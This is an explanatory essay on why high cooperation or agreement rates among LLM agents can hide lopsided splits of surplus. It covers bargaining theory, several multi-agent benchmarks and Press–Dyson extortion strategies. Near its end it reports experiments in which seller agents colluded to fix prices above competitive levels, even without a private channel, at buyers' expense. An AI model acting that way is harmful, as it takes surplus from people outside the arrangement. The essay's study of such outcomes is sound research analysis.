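# Why high cooperation rates between AI agents can coexist with exploitative outcomes

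## Cooperation, surplus and who gets it

When two parties cooperate, they usually create a gain that neither could have had alone, and they then have to divide it. For example, if a seller can supply an item for $40 and a buyer values it at $100, any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale. The sale creates $60 of value whatever the price. At $70, the seller and buyer each gain $30. At $94, the seller gains $54 and the buyer $6, so the seller gets 90% of the benefit. A researcher who counts deals would record one successful agreement in either case.

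Economists call this a bargaining situation. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) defines it as one where the players share an interest in cooperating but have conflicting interests over exactly how. In Muthoo's example, a homeowner would accept £50,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. Both want the sale, but each pound added to the price moves a pound from the buyer to the seller.

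People increasingly use software to negotiate. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and an LLM agent is an LLM with tools that turn its output into actions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading environment in which the model first reasons in private and then issues commands. It can propose a price, accept or reject the other side's price, send an ordinary message, or end the talks. Because formal offers are separate from chat, a program can later work out exactly what each side agreed to and what it gained.

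An agent's gains and losses go to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Agents have already traded for principals outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), they traded the real belongings of 69 employees. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem of reconciling several principals whose interests all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, because two perfectly loyal agents can still agree on a price of $94, at which the buyer's principal pays $24 more than at $70.

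### Two meanings of cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues use "cooperation" broadly, to mean agents seeking ways to improve their joint welfare. They are interested in cases with mixed motives, where the parties' interests partly align and partly conflict. Researchers who run experiments on AI agents need something they can count, and they use "cooperation" for two different things.

The first is a choice of action in a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of how LLM agents behave in such games, use these payoffs:

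| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, you get 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns one extra point either way, so a player who cares only about her own score can defect without guessing what the other will do. If both reason like this, both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other's by two, so the pair's combined score is highest when both cooperate.

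The cooperation rate is the fraction of moves in which agents choose the cooperative action.

Researchers also use "cooperation" to mean reaching agreement in a negotiation. They usually measure this by the agreement rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal.

A model that rarely cooperates in social dilemmas can still reach agreement in nearly all its negotiations. Tewolde and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the other recent models they tested nearly always defected in one-shot social dilemmas. In the simulated sales in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), GPT-5.2 closed at least 98.8% of its deals. In the dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. In a negotiation where some price would benefit both sides, an agent that walks away gains nothing, so even a wholly selfish agent has a reason to settle. A high agreement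 rate is therefore weak evidence of goodwill.

Both meanings apply when the parties to a trade cannot rely on each other to deliver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two people who each own a cap that the other would prefer. Each must choose whether to hand over their cap, and each is better off keeping it, whatever the other does. The same is true of the $40 item if the parties agree on $70 and each must send the money or the goods without knowing whether the other will. A seller who collects the money and ships nothing gains $70 instead of $30, while one who ships and receives no money loses $40. The buyer is likewise better off not paying, whatever the seller does.

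This is a prisoner's dilemma at a price of $70, and it is still one at $94, where honouring the deal brings the seller $54 and the buyer $6. The definition requires only that each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't compare one player's payoffs with the other's. Both sides could therefore honour the $94 deal every time, for a cooperation rate of 100%, and the buyer would get a tenth of the gain.

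### Measuring the gain

The *reservation price* is the worst price a party would accept, $40 for the seller and $100 for the buyer. The *disagreement payoff* is what a party gets without a deal, and that party's gain is measured from it. In the simple sale it is zero for both parties, since the seller avoids her $40 cost and the buyer keeps his money. The *surplus* is the parties' total gain from the deal, here $60. The price does not change the surplus, because each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer.

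A party's *surplus share is* its gain over its disagreement payoff, divided by all parties' total gain. At a price *p*, the seller's share is (*p* − 40) / 60 and the buyer's is (100 − *p*) / 60. At $94, the seller gets 90% of the surplus and the buyer gets 10%.

An *outside option* is the best alternative a party has if it walks away. Suppose a second buyer has offered the seller $55. She can now gain $15 without the first buyer, so a sale to him adds only $45 to what the two of them would have otherwise. A price of $70 is no longer an even split relative to this new baseline, because the seller gets $15 of the $45 and the buyer gets $30. A surplus share therefore means little unless the baseline is known. Bergemann and colleagues and Miceli-Barone and colleagues both keep the baseline simple by giving each side zero if the talks fail.

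*Efficiency* is the surplus the parties realise as a fraction of the largest surplus available. One sale at any price is fully efficient, and a failed negotiation has an efficiency of zero. If nine out of ten such sales go through, efficiency is 90%. Delay can also lower efficiency: if an item loses $15 of its value to the buyer while two agents argue, the surplus falls from $60 to $45, an efficiency of 75%.

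Delay can reduce the surplus LLM agents get from negotiating, and agreement rates don't measure this loss. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which a buyer who knew the state of demand bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, leaving aside the cost of delay, realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic benchmark. When Liang and Xu included a cost for waiting, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the best possible surplus to delay.

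A high agreement rate also doesn't mean that both sides gained. If a seller values an item at $40 and a buyer values it at $100, a sale at $110 gains the seller $70 and loses the buyer $10, but it still counts as an agreement. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts at a loss to one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. In 200 of the 600 listings that Bergemann and colleagues used, no price could benefit both sides. The right result was no deal, so a higher agreement rate on those listings meant worse bargaining.

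The same terms apply to the prisoner's dilemma if mutual defection serves as the disagreement payoff. Suppose two agents play ten rounds, and one always cooperates while the other defects twice. The cooperation rate is 90%, or 18 of 20 moves. The cooperator finishes with 16 points and the defector with 22. Each would have had 10 from mutual defection, so their gains are 6 and 12, and the defector has taken two thirds of the surplus. The whole difference comes from the two rounds in which it defected. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that in a symmetric game, players who choose the same action get the same payoff by construction, so inequality can come only from rounds in which one player defects and the other cooperates.

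### Three separate questions

Cooperation and agreement rates indicate whether the parties cooperated, efficiency indicates how much surplus they created, and surplus shares indicate who got it. Muthoo separates efficiency from distribution, saying that a theory of bargaining must explain both whether the parties lose anything through delay or failure to agree and how they divide what is left.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that AI agents can close nearly every deal while the split of the surplus varies widely. Five models each played both buyer and seller of cheap goods such as rice and soap. In every round the two sides named a price at the same time, and if the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. Agreement rates ranged from 97.5% to 100%, and efficiency was just as high because any deal realised the full surplus. The buyer's share of that surplus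 ranged from about 32% to 70%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced both extremes while closing nearly every deal, and the only difference between the two conditions was which side knew the other's reservation price.

Averages can hide such differences. Across all of Liang and Xu's negotiations, buyers took 53.5% of the surplus, close to an even split. When each model bargained against itself, however, buyers averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen family. For one tier of Qwen models the figure was 91%, roughly the $94 sale with the roles reversed. More capable models realised more of the surplus, but a model's maker was a better guide than its capability to who captured that surplus.

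An agent that closes more deals may earn less for its principal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 LLM agents in 1,800 negotiations each against the same programmed opponents. The leading models closed almost all the deals worth closing but differed in how much surplus they extracted. The paper breaks down an agent's average gain as its agreement rate multiplied by its share when it agrees.

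An agent that always sells the $40 item for $58 earns $18 per negotiation, or 30% of the surplus. An agent that holds out for $88 gets 80% of the surplus in each deal but closes only 80% of the time, so it averages $38.40, or 64% of the available surplus. The second agent's principal is much better off, although the buyer and seller lose a fifth of the surplus they could have created and the buyer's average gain falls from $42 to $9.60. Zhang and colleagues call this average share "surplus efficiency", but it measures one side's success, not efficiency in the sense used above.

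Equality can mislead as well, because two agents can be equally badly off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always defect each get a payoff of 1, and two that always cooperate each get 2. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found a V-shaped relation between equality and joint welfare, with equal outcomes at low and high joint welfare and unequal ones in between.

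### Gaining from a deal and losing by it

As a working definition, exploitation means taking an unfair share of the surplus from another party. The exploited party may still gain from the interaction.

A transaction can exploit someone and still leave them better off. This can sound odd because people often think of exploitation as a kind of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker gains from the purchase because he values survival more than the money, yet most people would say that the seller took unfair advantage of him. The hiker is better off than he would be with no transaction but worse off than he would be with a fair one, because the seller has captured part of a surplus to which the hiker had a claim.

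Game theorists also use "exploitation" more loosely, without moral judgement, for any defection against a player who cooperates. A payoff table alone can't show whether someone was exploited in the moral sense. The buyer who pays $94 is $6 better off than with no sale and $24 worse off than at $70. Whether he was exploited depends on what the fair price was, and philosophers disagree about how to determine that.

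## What cooperation benchmarks count and what they discard

Researchers compare AI agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Most cooperation benchmarks score how often agents cooperate or how much they earn on average. Only some of these scores let a reader work out who gained, and without knowing how the gains were split, nobody can judge whether the split was fair.

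### What a cooperation rate fixes

In the prisoner's dilemma above, each cooperative move adds one point to the pair's total, so the cooperation rate determines the surplus. Over ten rounds at 80% cooperation, two players make 16 cooperative moves and create a surplus of 16 points.

The cooperation rate doesn't determine how the points are divided between the players. At a rate of 80%, each player gains 8 points if both defect twice. If one player defects four times and the other never does, the rate is still 80%, but the defector gains 14 points and the cooperator gains 2.

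The surplus is split most unevenly when only one player ever defects. At a cooperation rate *c* of at least 50%, that player cooperates in a fraction 2*c* − 1 of the rounds. The other player, who always cooperates, earns 2 points in those rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 4*c* − 2. She would have earned 1 point per round under mutual defection, so her gain is 4*c* − 3 per round, out of a surplus of 2*c*.

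| Cooperation rate | Smallest share of the surplus either player can have |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 95% | 42% |
| 100% | 50% |

When the cooperation rate is below 75%, a player who always cooperates can end up worse off than under mutual defection. Near 100%, the rate reliably indicates how the payoff is split, and in a one-shot game mutual cooperation gives each player exactly half. The rate is reliable here because the payoffs are symmetric and each player has only two actions. It isn't a reliable guide to the $94 sale, where the payoffs are unequal.

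A symmetric game can also have unequal outcomes if players choose how much to contribute. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. The group reaches the target if all six pay 20 units each in total, or if five pay 24 each and the sixth pays nothing. In the second case, five players keep 16 units each and the sixth keeps 40, but the success rate is 100% either way.

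Huynh and colleagues prove that whoever contributes less in a group earns more, whether or not the group reaches its target, unless missing it makes the catastrophe certain. When they simulated agents copying whichever model earned more, the lowest-contributing model spread within a single group of six, and the group then reached its target less often.

### CoopEval's averages

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, scores payoffs instead of moves. One of its four games is the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one receives that number plus 2 points, and the other receives that number minus 2. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among all three. In the trust game, an investor decides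 whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. They used six models and ran nearly every combination of models three times. The agents first played the unmodified games, then played them with four mechanisms, each of which can in theory sustain cooperation among selfish players:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember their recent rounds.
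- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but can see a new partner's record. An extended version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator, whose rules are public, move for them.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

Under mediation and contracts, the agents themselves propose the terms and vote on them. On the normalised scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

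| Mechanism | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | −0.132 | 0.143 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.496 | 0.650 |
| Reputation | 0.321 | 0.200 | 0.399 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.227 | 0.089 | 0.315 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.243 | 0.868 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.450 | 1.138 |

Without a mechanism, the agents achieved about 7% of the possible gain, because the recent models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the exception and cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It scored −0.132, less than it would have scored if all the agents had defected.

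Contracts produced the highest average score and the widest gap between models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, the average rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts.

Each model's overall score pools its results across all partners and both roles, which can hide a very unequal result in the trust game. If both players cooperate, each gets 10 points. If the investor invests and the partner keeps the returns, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20. The average is 10 in both cases, so both score a perfect 1. A model that always invested in one role and always kept the money in the other would get a perfect score against itself, even though its investor would get less than the 4 points each player receives from mutual defection.

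The paper's headline scores don't show how the payoffs were divided between the two players, but a reader can work out much of this from an appendix, which gives both players' payoffs for each pairing of models.

### How contracts separate cooperation from the split

In all four of CoopEval's unmodified games, mutual cooperation gives every player the same payoff. Contracts can change this. Imagine that players A and B in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract with two terms: if both cooperate, A pays B 0.8 points, and if only one defects, the defector pays the other 2 points. Their payoffs become:

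| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 1.2, B gets 2.8 | A gets 2, B gets 1 |
| **A defects** | A gets 1, B gets 2 | 1 each |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A has reason to sign, since it gets 1.2 points instead of the 1 point it would get if both defected. Both then cooperate every time, and their average payoff is 2, a perfect normalised score. But A gains 0.2 points and B gains 1.8, the same 10–90 split as in the $94 sale.

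Something similar seems to have happened in CoopEval's public goods game. With contracts, the average payoff was 1.438 points, close to the 1.5 that each player gets when everyone contributes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.846, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, while Alibaba's small Qwen model averaged 1.776. The overall average is so close to the maximum that there must have been few defections, so payments between players probably explain most of the gap. Claude's figure is very uncertain (±0.624), and the loss may come from a few bad contracts. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They also note that some kinds of contract rule out wasteful outcomes but can distribute welfare unequally.

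### Sharing a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, which tests whether LLM agents can share a renewable resource without exhausting it. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

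Survival time is the number of months before collapse, up to 12. Efficiency is the total catch as a fraction of what the group could have taken sustainably. Neither depends on who catches the fish. One agent could take 46 tons a month and leave the other four with 1 ton each, and the lake would still survive all 12 months at full efficiency. GovSim also measures over-usage, but it compares each agent's catch with the sustainable limit for the whole group. A catch of 46 tons is below that limit, so it doesn't count as over-usage.

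GovSim has a separate equality score that would detect this. It uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 100 when all agents catch the same amount. The 46-ton example would score 28. The score shows how unequal the catches were but not which agent caught the most, because swapping two agents' catches leaves it unchanged.

In the original tests, high equality was common even among groups that failed. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, with an equality score of 94.4. Meta's Llama-3-70B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run and still scored 90.7 for equality. Piatti and colleagues then added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents and instructed it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7.

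Piatti and colleagues caution that no single number can describe the state of such a game, but some later studies drop the equality score or give it little weight. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) follows GovSim but evaluates only survival time and efficiency. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's measures into one score and gives equality an eighth of the weight. Under this combined score, the group in which one agent takes 46 of the 50 tons would lose only 0.09 out of 1 for inequality.

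This matters most when one agent has more power than the others. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a similar game with four agents, then added a version in which one of them, the "boss", chose after seeing what the other three had taken. With OpenAI's GPT-5 in every role, the resource survived all 12 rounds in every run, with or without a boss. Adding a boss left efficiency at the maximum of 1.0 and slightly raised the total payoff. But the boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while the other three agents did so in only 8% of their moves.

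Borah's equality score fell only from 1.000 to 0.938, partly because each agent's payoff includes an equal share of whatever stays in the pool, which brings the totals closer together. GPT-5 was also unusually stable. Across the six models in the main results, adding a boss cut the survival rate by an average of 53%, so unequal power often destroyed cooperation rather than being masked by it.

### Negotiations and contests

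*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, in which pairs of models trade resources, divide money or haggle over a price. It reports each agent's average payoff and its win rate, which is the fraction of games, excluding ties, in which the agent ends up with more than the other side.

A win rate omits the margin of victory and can favour tactics that bring in no extra money. In a game about dividing $100, researchers told GPT-4 to be cunning and to insult its opponent. It won 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the instruction, because some negotiations now ended with no deal.

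Average payoffs show more about how the agents divided the surplus. In the haggling game, the seller valued an item at 40 and the buyer at 60, so a deal created a surplus of 20. GPT-4 bought at an average price of 41, which gave it 95% of the surplus. A reader can calculate this share because Bianchi and colleagues fixed both reservation prices and reported the buyers' results separately. If they had averaged over the two roles, the imbalance could have disappeared. A model that trades with a copy of itself at 41 gains 19 as the buyer and 1 as the seller, for an average of 10, the same as if it had split the surplus equally by trading at 50.

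Contests tend to discard more because they need a single number to rank their entrants. The Melting Pot contest placed AI agents in simulated worlds with other agents supplied by the organisers. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 teams took part and that the final round used 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. An entry's score was the average reward of the submitted agents, rescaled against a set of baselines.

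This average is the same whether three submitted agents earn 10 points each or one earns 30 and the others nothing. It also leaves out the organisers' agents, so an entry can score well by taking from them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes the test suite, explains that the total reward of all agents wouldn't work as a general measure because it is always zero in some of the games. It suggests tracking the other agents' rewards, and how fairly everyone shares any benefit or harm, as secondary measures.

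A high score in the contest wasn't good evidence of cooperation either. Tešić and colleagues estimated the entrants' cooperative abilities and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require those abilities. The winning team had reportedly hard-coded its strategy for particular environments.

The 2024 Concordia contest tested LLM agents in situations played out in words, including haggling and a labour dispute. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) set out the scoring principle in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They classify the possible strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative in advance, then score an agent by the proportion of the group that plays cooperatively together. The score doesn't include payoffs, so readers can't infer from it how the agents split them.

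### Why researchers still count cooperation

Smith and colleagues chose this approach deliberately. Counting cooperative strategies avoids having to compare how much each player gained. That comparison requires a common scale, which is easy to find when both gains are in dollars but hard when one agent wants a quiet pub and another wants to see its friends. A cooperation rate is also simple to calculate from a record of moves, and it has the same range in every game.

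Cooperation rates are a good way to detect mutual defection, which is often a bigger problem than how agents divide the surplus because it can leave little to divide. In CoopEval's unmodified games, the agents lost about 93% of the possible gain. In GovSim's main results, eight of the thirteen models lasted less than two months on average. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

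This argument gets weaker as agents get better at cooperating. After the simulated switch to better-earning models, CoopEval's average score under contracts was 0.999. At that level the agents capture almost all of the available surplus, so any remaining difference between outcomes lies in how they divide it.

### Buyers outside the count

All these scores cover only the agents in the game, but cooperation between them can harm others. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a market. Each had the same wholesale cost, 10 per item, and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded by using the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

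For the sellers, this is a social dilemma. Each can gain by undercutting the rest, but all earn more if nobody does. If a buyer values the item at 20 and competition pushes the price down to 11, she keeps 9 of the 10 points of surplus. If the sellers all hold out for 18, she gets 2 points and they get 8. A benchmark that scored only the sellers would record the first outcome as defection and the second as full cooperation, perhaps with an equal split among the sellers. Anthropic gave no figure for what the collusion cost buyers.

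Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had already found a similar pattern in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their LLM pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, so the sellers' extra profit came from buyers who had no part in the arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues likewise warn about their own work that cooperation among agents that disregard everyone else can lower overall welfare.

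## Repeated play: how one side can extort a cooperator

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would split the surplus equally, but neither player has a selfish reason to cooperate. Repeating the game gives them one, because a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. The same threat can also sustain a very unequal split.

### What repetition makes possible

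The main result about repeated games is the folk theorem, which applies when the players don't know which round will be the last. Players are patient if future rounds are likely enough, or matter enough, to weigh against a quick gain. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that some pattern of moves could produce can arise in an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

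With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used above, a player who always defects gets at least 1 point per round. Any pattern that gives both players more than 1 therefore qualifies. Suppose A and B follow a five-round cycle in which both cooperate for three rounds, then A defects for two while B keeps cooperating. A averages 2.4 points per round and B averages 1.2. If either player departs from the cycle, both defect for the rest of the game, a punishment known as a grim trigger.

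B can gain a point at any time by defecting, but after that earns 1 point per round instead of an average of 1.2. If each round has a 95% chance of being followed by another, B does better by staying in the cycle. If the chance is only 80%, B does better by defecting as soon as A's two free rounds begin.

The folk theorem identifies which outcomes can be stable but doesn't determine which one will occur. Equal cooperation, the lopsided cycle and permanent mutual defection are all equilibria.

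Tewolde and colleagues prove a related theorem for the mechanisms in CoopEval. If a combination of actions would give every player more than they get in an equilibrium of the one-shot game, such as mutual defection, then the players can get those higher payoffs in equilibrium under mediation or contracts. The same is true under repetition and the extended version of reputation, if another round is likely enough. The theorem doesn't exclude bad equilibria, such as everyone defecting throughout.

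The theorem also doesn't determine how the players divide the gain, because it requires only that each of them gains something. This makes little difference in CoopEval's own games, where mutual cooperation gives everyone the same payoff. But the $70 sale and the $94 sale both satisfy the theorem. Suppose the buyer and seller trade one item a week, and stop trading for good the first time either cheats. A buyer who takes the item without paying gains $100 once. At $70, paying is worth at least as much to him as cheating if the chance of another trade is at least 70%. At $94, he gains only $6 a week by paying, so the chance must be at least 94%. The lopsided deal therefore requires a higher chance of another trade, but if the chance is high enough, both sides can honour the deal every time.

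### How to enforce an unequal split

In these equilibria, both players have to know the pattern and follow it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal ratio of gains alone, whatever the other does. An extortion strategy enforces this relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs:

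own payoff − *P* = χ × (other's payoff − *P*)

*P* is the payoff from mutual defection, so each side of the equation measures a gain over the disagreement payoff. The extortion factor χ (chi) is the ratio of the extortioner's gain to the other player's gain. At χ = 7, the extortioner gains seven points for every point the other player gains, which is 87.5% of the surplus.

The extortioner only has to remember the previous round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone. To find each probability, start with 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. Then add a small constant φ (phi) multiplied by the extortioner's gain in that round minus χ times the other player's gain. The constant has to be small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. With χ = 7, the largest value that works is 1/15:

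| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Extortioner's gain | Other's gain | Adjustment | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | (1 − 7) / 15 = −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cooperated, other defected | −1 | 2 | (−1 − 14) / 15 = −1 | 0 |
| Defected, other cooperated | 2 | −1 | (2 + 7) / 15 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each adjustment is the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't rise or fall forever. Since each change is proportional to the extortioner's gain minus seven times the other player's gain, that difference must also average zero, which is the relation the extortioner wanted. This holds however the other player behaves. In their proof, Press and Dyson choose the probabilities so that a determinant, a number calculated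 from a grid of other numbers, equals zero, and so they named the whole family "zero-determinant strategies".

With these payoffs, the extortioner cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. This resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, except that tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation.

Each time the other player cooperates, it gives up 1 point and has a 60% chance of getting 2 back, for an average net gain of 0.2. The extortioner receives 2 points and has a 60% chance of giving up 1, for an average net gain of 1.4. Each cooperative move therefore helps both players on average, but it helps the extortioner seven times as much.

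The other player maximises its own score by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 60% of rounds, so the cooperation rate for the pair is 80%. The extortioner averages 2.4 points and its partner 1.2. Their gains are 1.4 and 0.2, so the extortioner gets 87.5% of the surplus, the most unequal split possible at that cooperation rate. The same calculation gives the results for other extortion factors:

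| χ | Extortioner's cooperation rate | Pair's cooperation rate | Payoffs | Extortioner's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 and 2.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 2.20 and 1.60 | 67% |
| 7 | 60% | 80% | 2.40 and 1.20 | 87.5% |
| 9 | 58% | 79% | 2.42 and 1.16 | 90% |
| 99 | 51% | 75% | 2.49 and 1.02 | 99% |

As the extortion factor χ grows, the extortioner's share of the surplus approaches 100%, yet the pair's cooperation rate stays above 75%. At χ = 9, the split is the same as in the $94 sale.

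An extortioner can demand only so much in practice, because the partner gains less from cooperating as χ rises. At χ = 99, the partner's gain over mutual defection is less than 0.02 points per round. A player that learns by trial and error might never notice such a small difference.

Press and Dyson simulated a learner that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy, keeping those that raised its score. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the learner ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score of 3.94 while earning 1.59 itself. A longer memory wouldn't have helped the learner, since they also proved that it gives no advantage against a player who remembers only one round.

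A player who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy has another option. Press and Dyson compare this player's position to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The victim can defect, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope of getting better terms. But if the extortioner never changes its strategy, the victim only loses by defecting.

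### Why extortion can fail in a population

Extortioners do badly against each other. Neither cooperates after mutual defection, so two that start by defecting never stop, and each earns 1 point per round.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, contrast extortionate strategies with generous ones, which use the same mathematics in reverse. A generous player ensures that either both players get the full reward for mutual cooperation or the generous player earns less than the other. The generous counterpart of the extortioner above always cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and cooperates 40% of the time after a defection. When the players' combined payoff is lower than it would be under full cooperation, the generous player bears seven eighths of the loss.

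These are the average scores when the two strategies meet:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner earns** | 1.000 | 1.875 |
| **Generous player earns** | 1.125 | 2.000 |

When an extortioner plays a generous player, the extortioner wins by 1.875 to 1.125. But against either type of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. If players meet at random and copy whoever earns more, generosity spreads even though a generous player never outscores anyone it meets. Stewart and Plotkin found that selection replaces extortioners with generous players, and that extortioners can't displace generous players. The result also held when they allowed all strategies in the repeated game to evolve.

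The outcome depends on who else is in the population and how quickly they adapt. An extortioner earns 2.4 against a player who cooperates unconditionally, so extortion would stay profitable if such players kept appearing. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) studies both competition within a single population and the case where extortioners change their strategies more slowly than their partners. Changing more slowly favours the extortioners, because their partners learn to cooperate before the extortioners learn to stop exploiting them.

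### People facing an extortioner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The program used strong extortion, mild extortion, strong generosity or mild generosity. The strong extortioner had an extortion factor of 3. The researchers didn't tell the students that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Mutual cooperation paid each side 30 euro cents per round and mutual defection paid 10.

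The extortioners outscored the students they played, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the generous programs did. The strong and mild extortioners averaged 19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, compared with 23.7 and 23.5 for the strong and mild generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners, about half the 67.7% rate against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated.

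Judging by their total earnings, the students facing strong extortion averaged about 13 cents per round. The extortioner therefore took about 77% of a 12-cent surplus. The strong generous program took about 43% of a 32-cent surplus, so it earned more than the extortioner.

The students lost money by resisting extortion. Against the strong extortioner, each ten-percentage-point drop in a student's cooperation rate reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents per round and the student's by 1.1 cents. Over half of all the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

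Extortion was profitable in a later experiment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that Hilbe and colleagues' students had too little time to learn, or were reacting to what they took to be an unfair person. The researchers had 256 students play 60 or 500 rounds against the same strong extortioner or the same strong generous program, and told only half of them that they were facing a computer.

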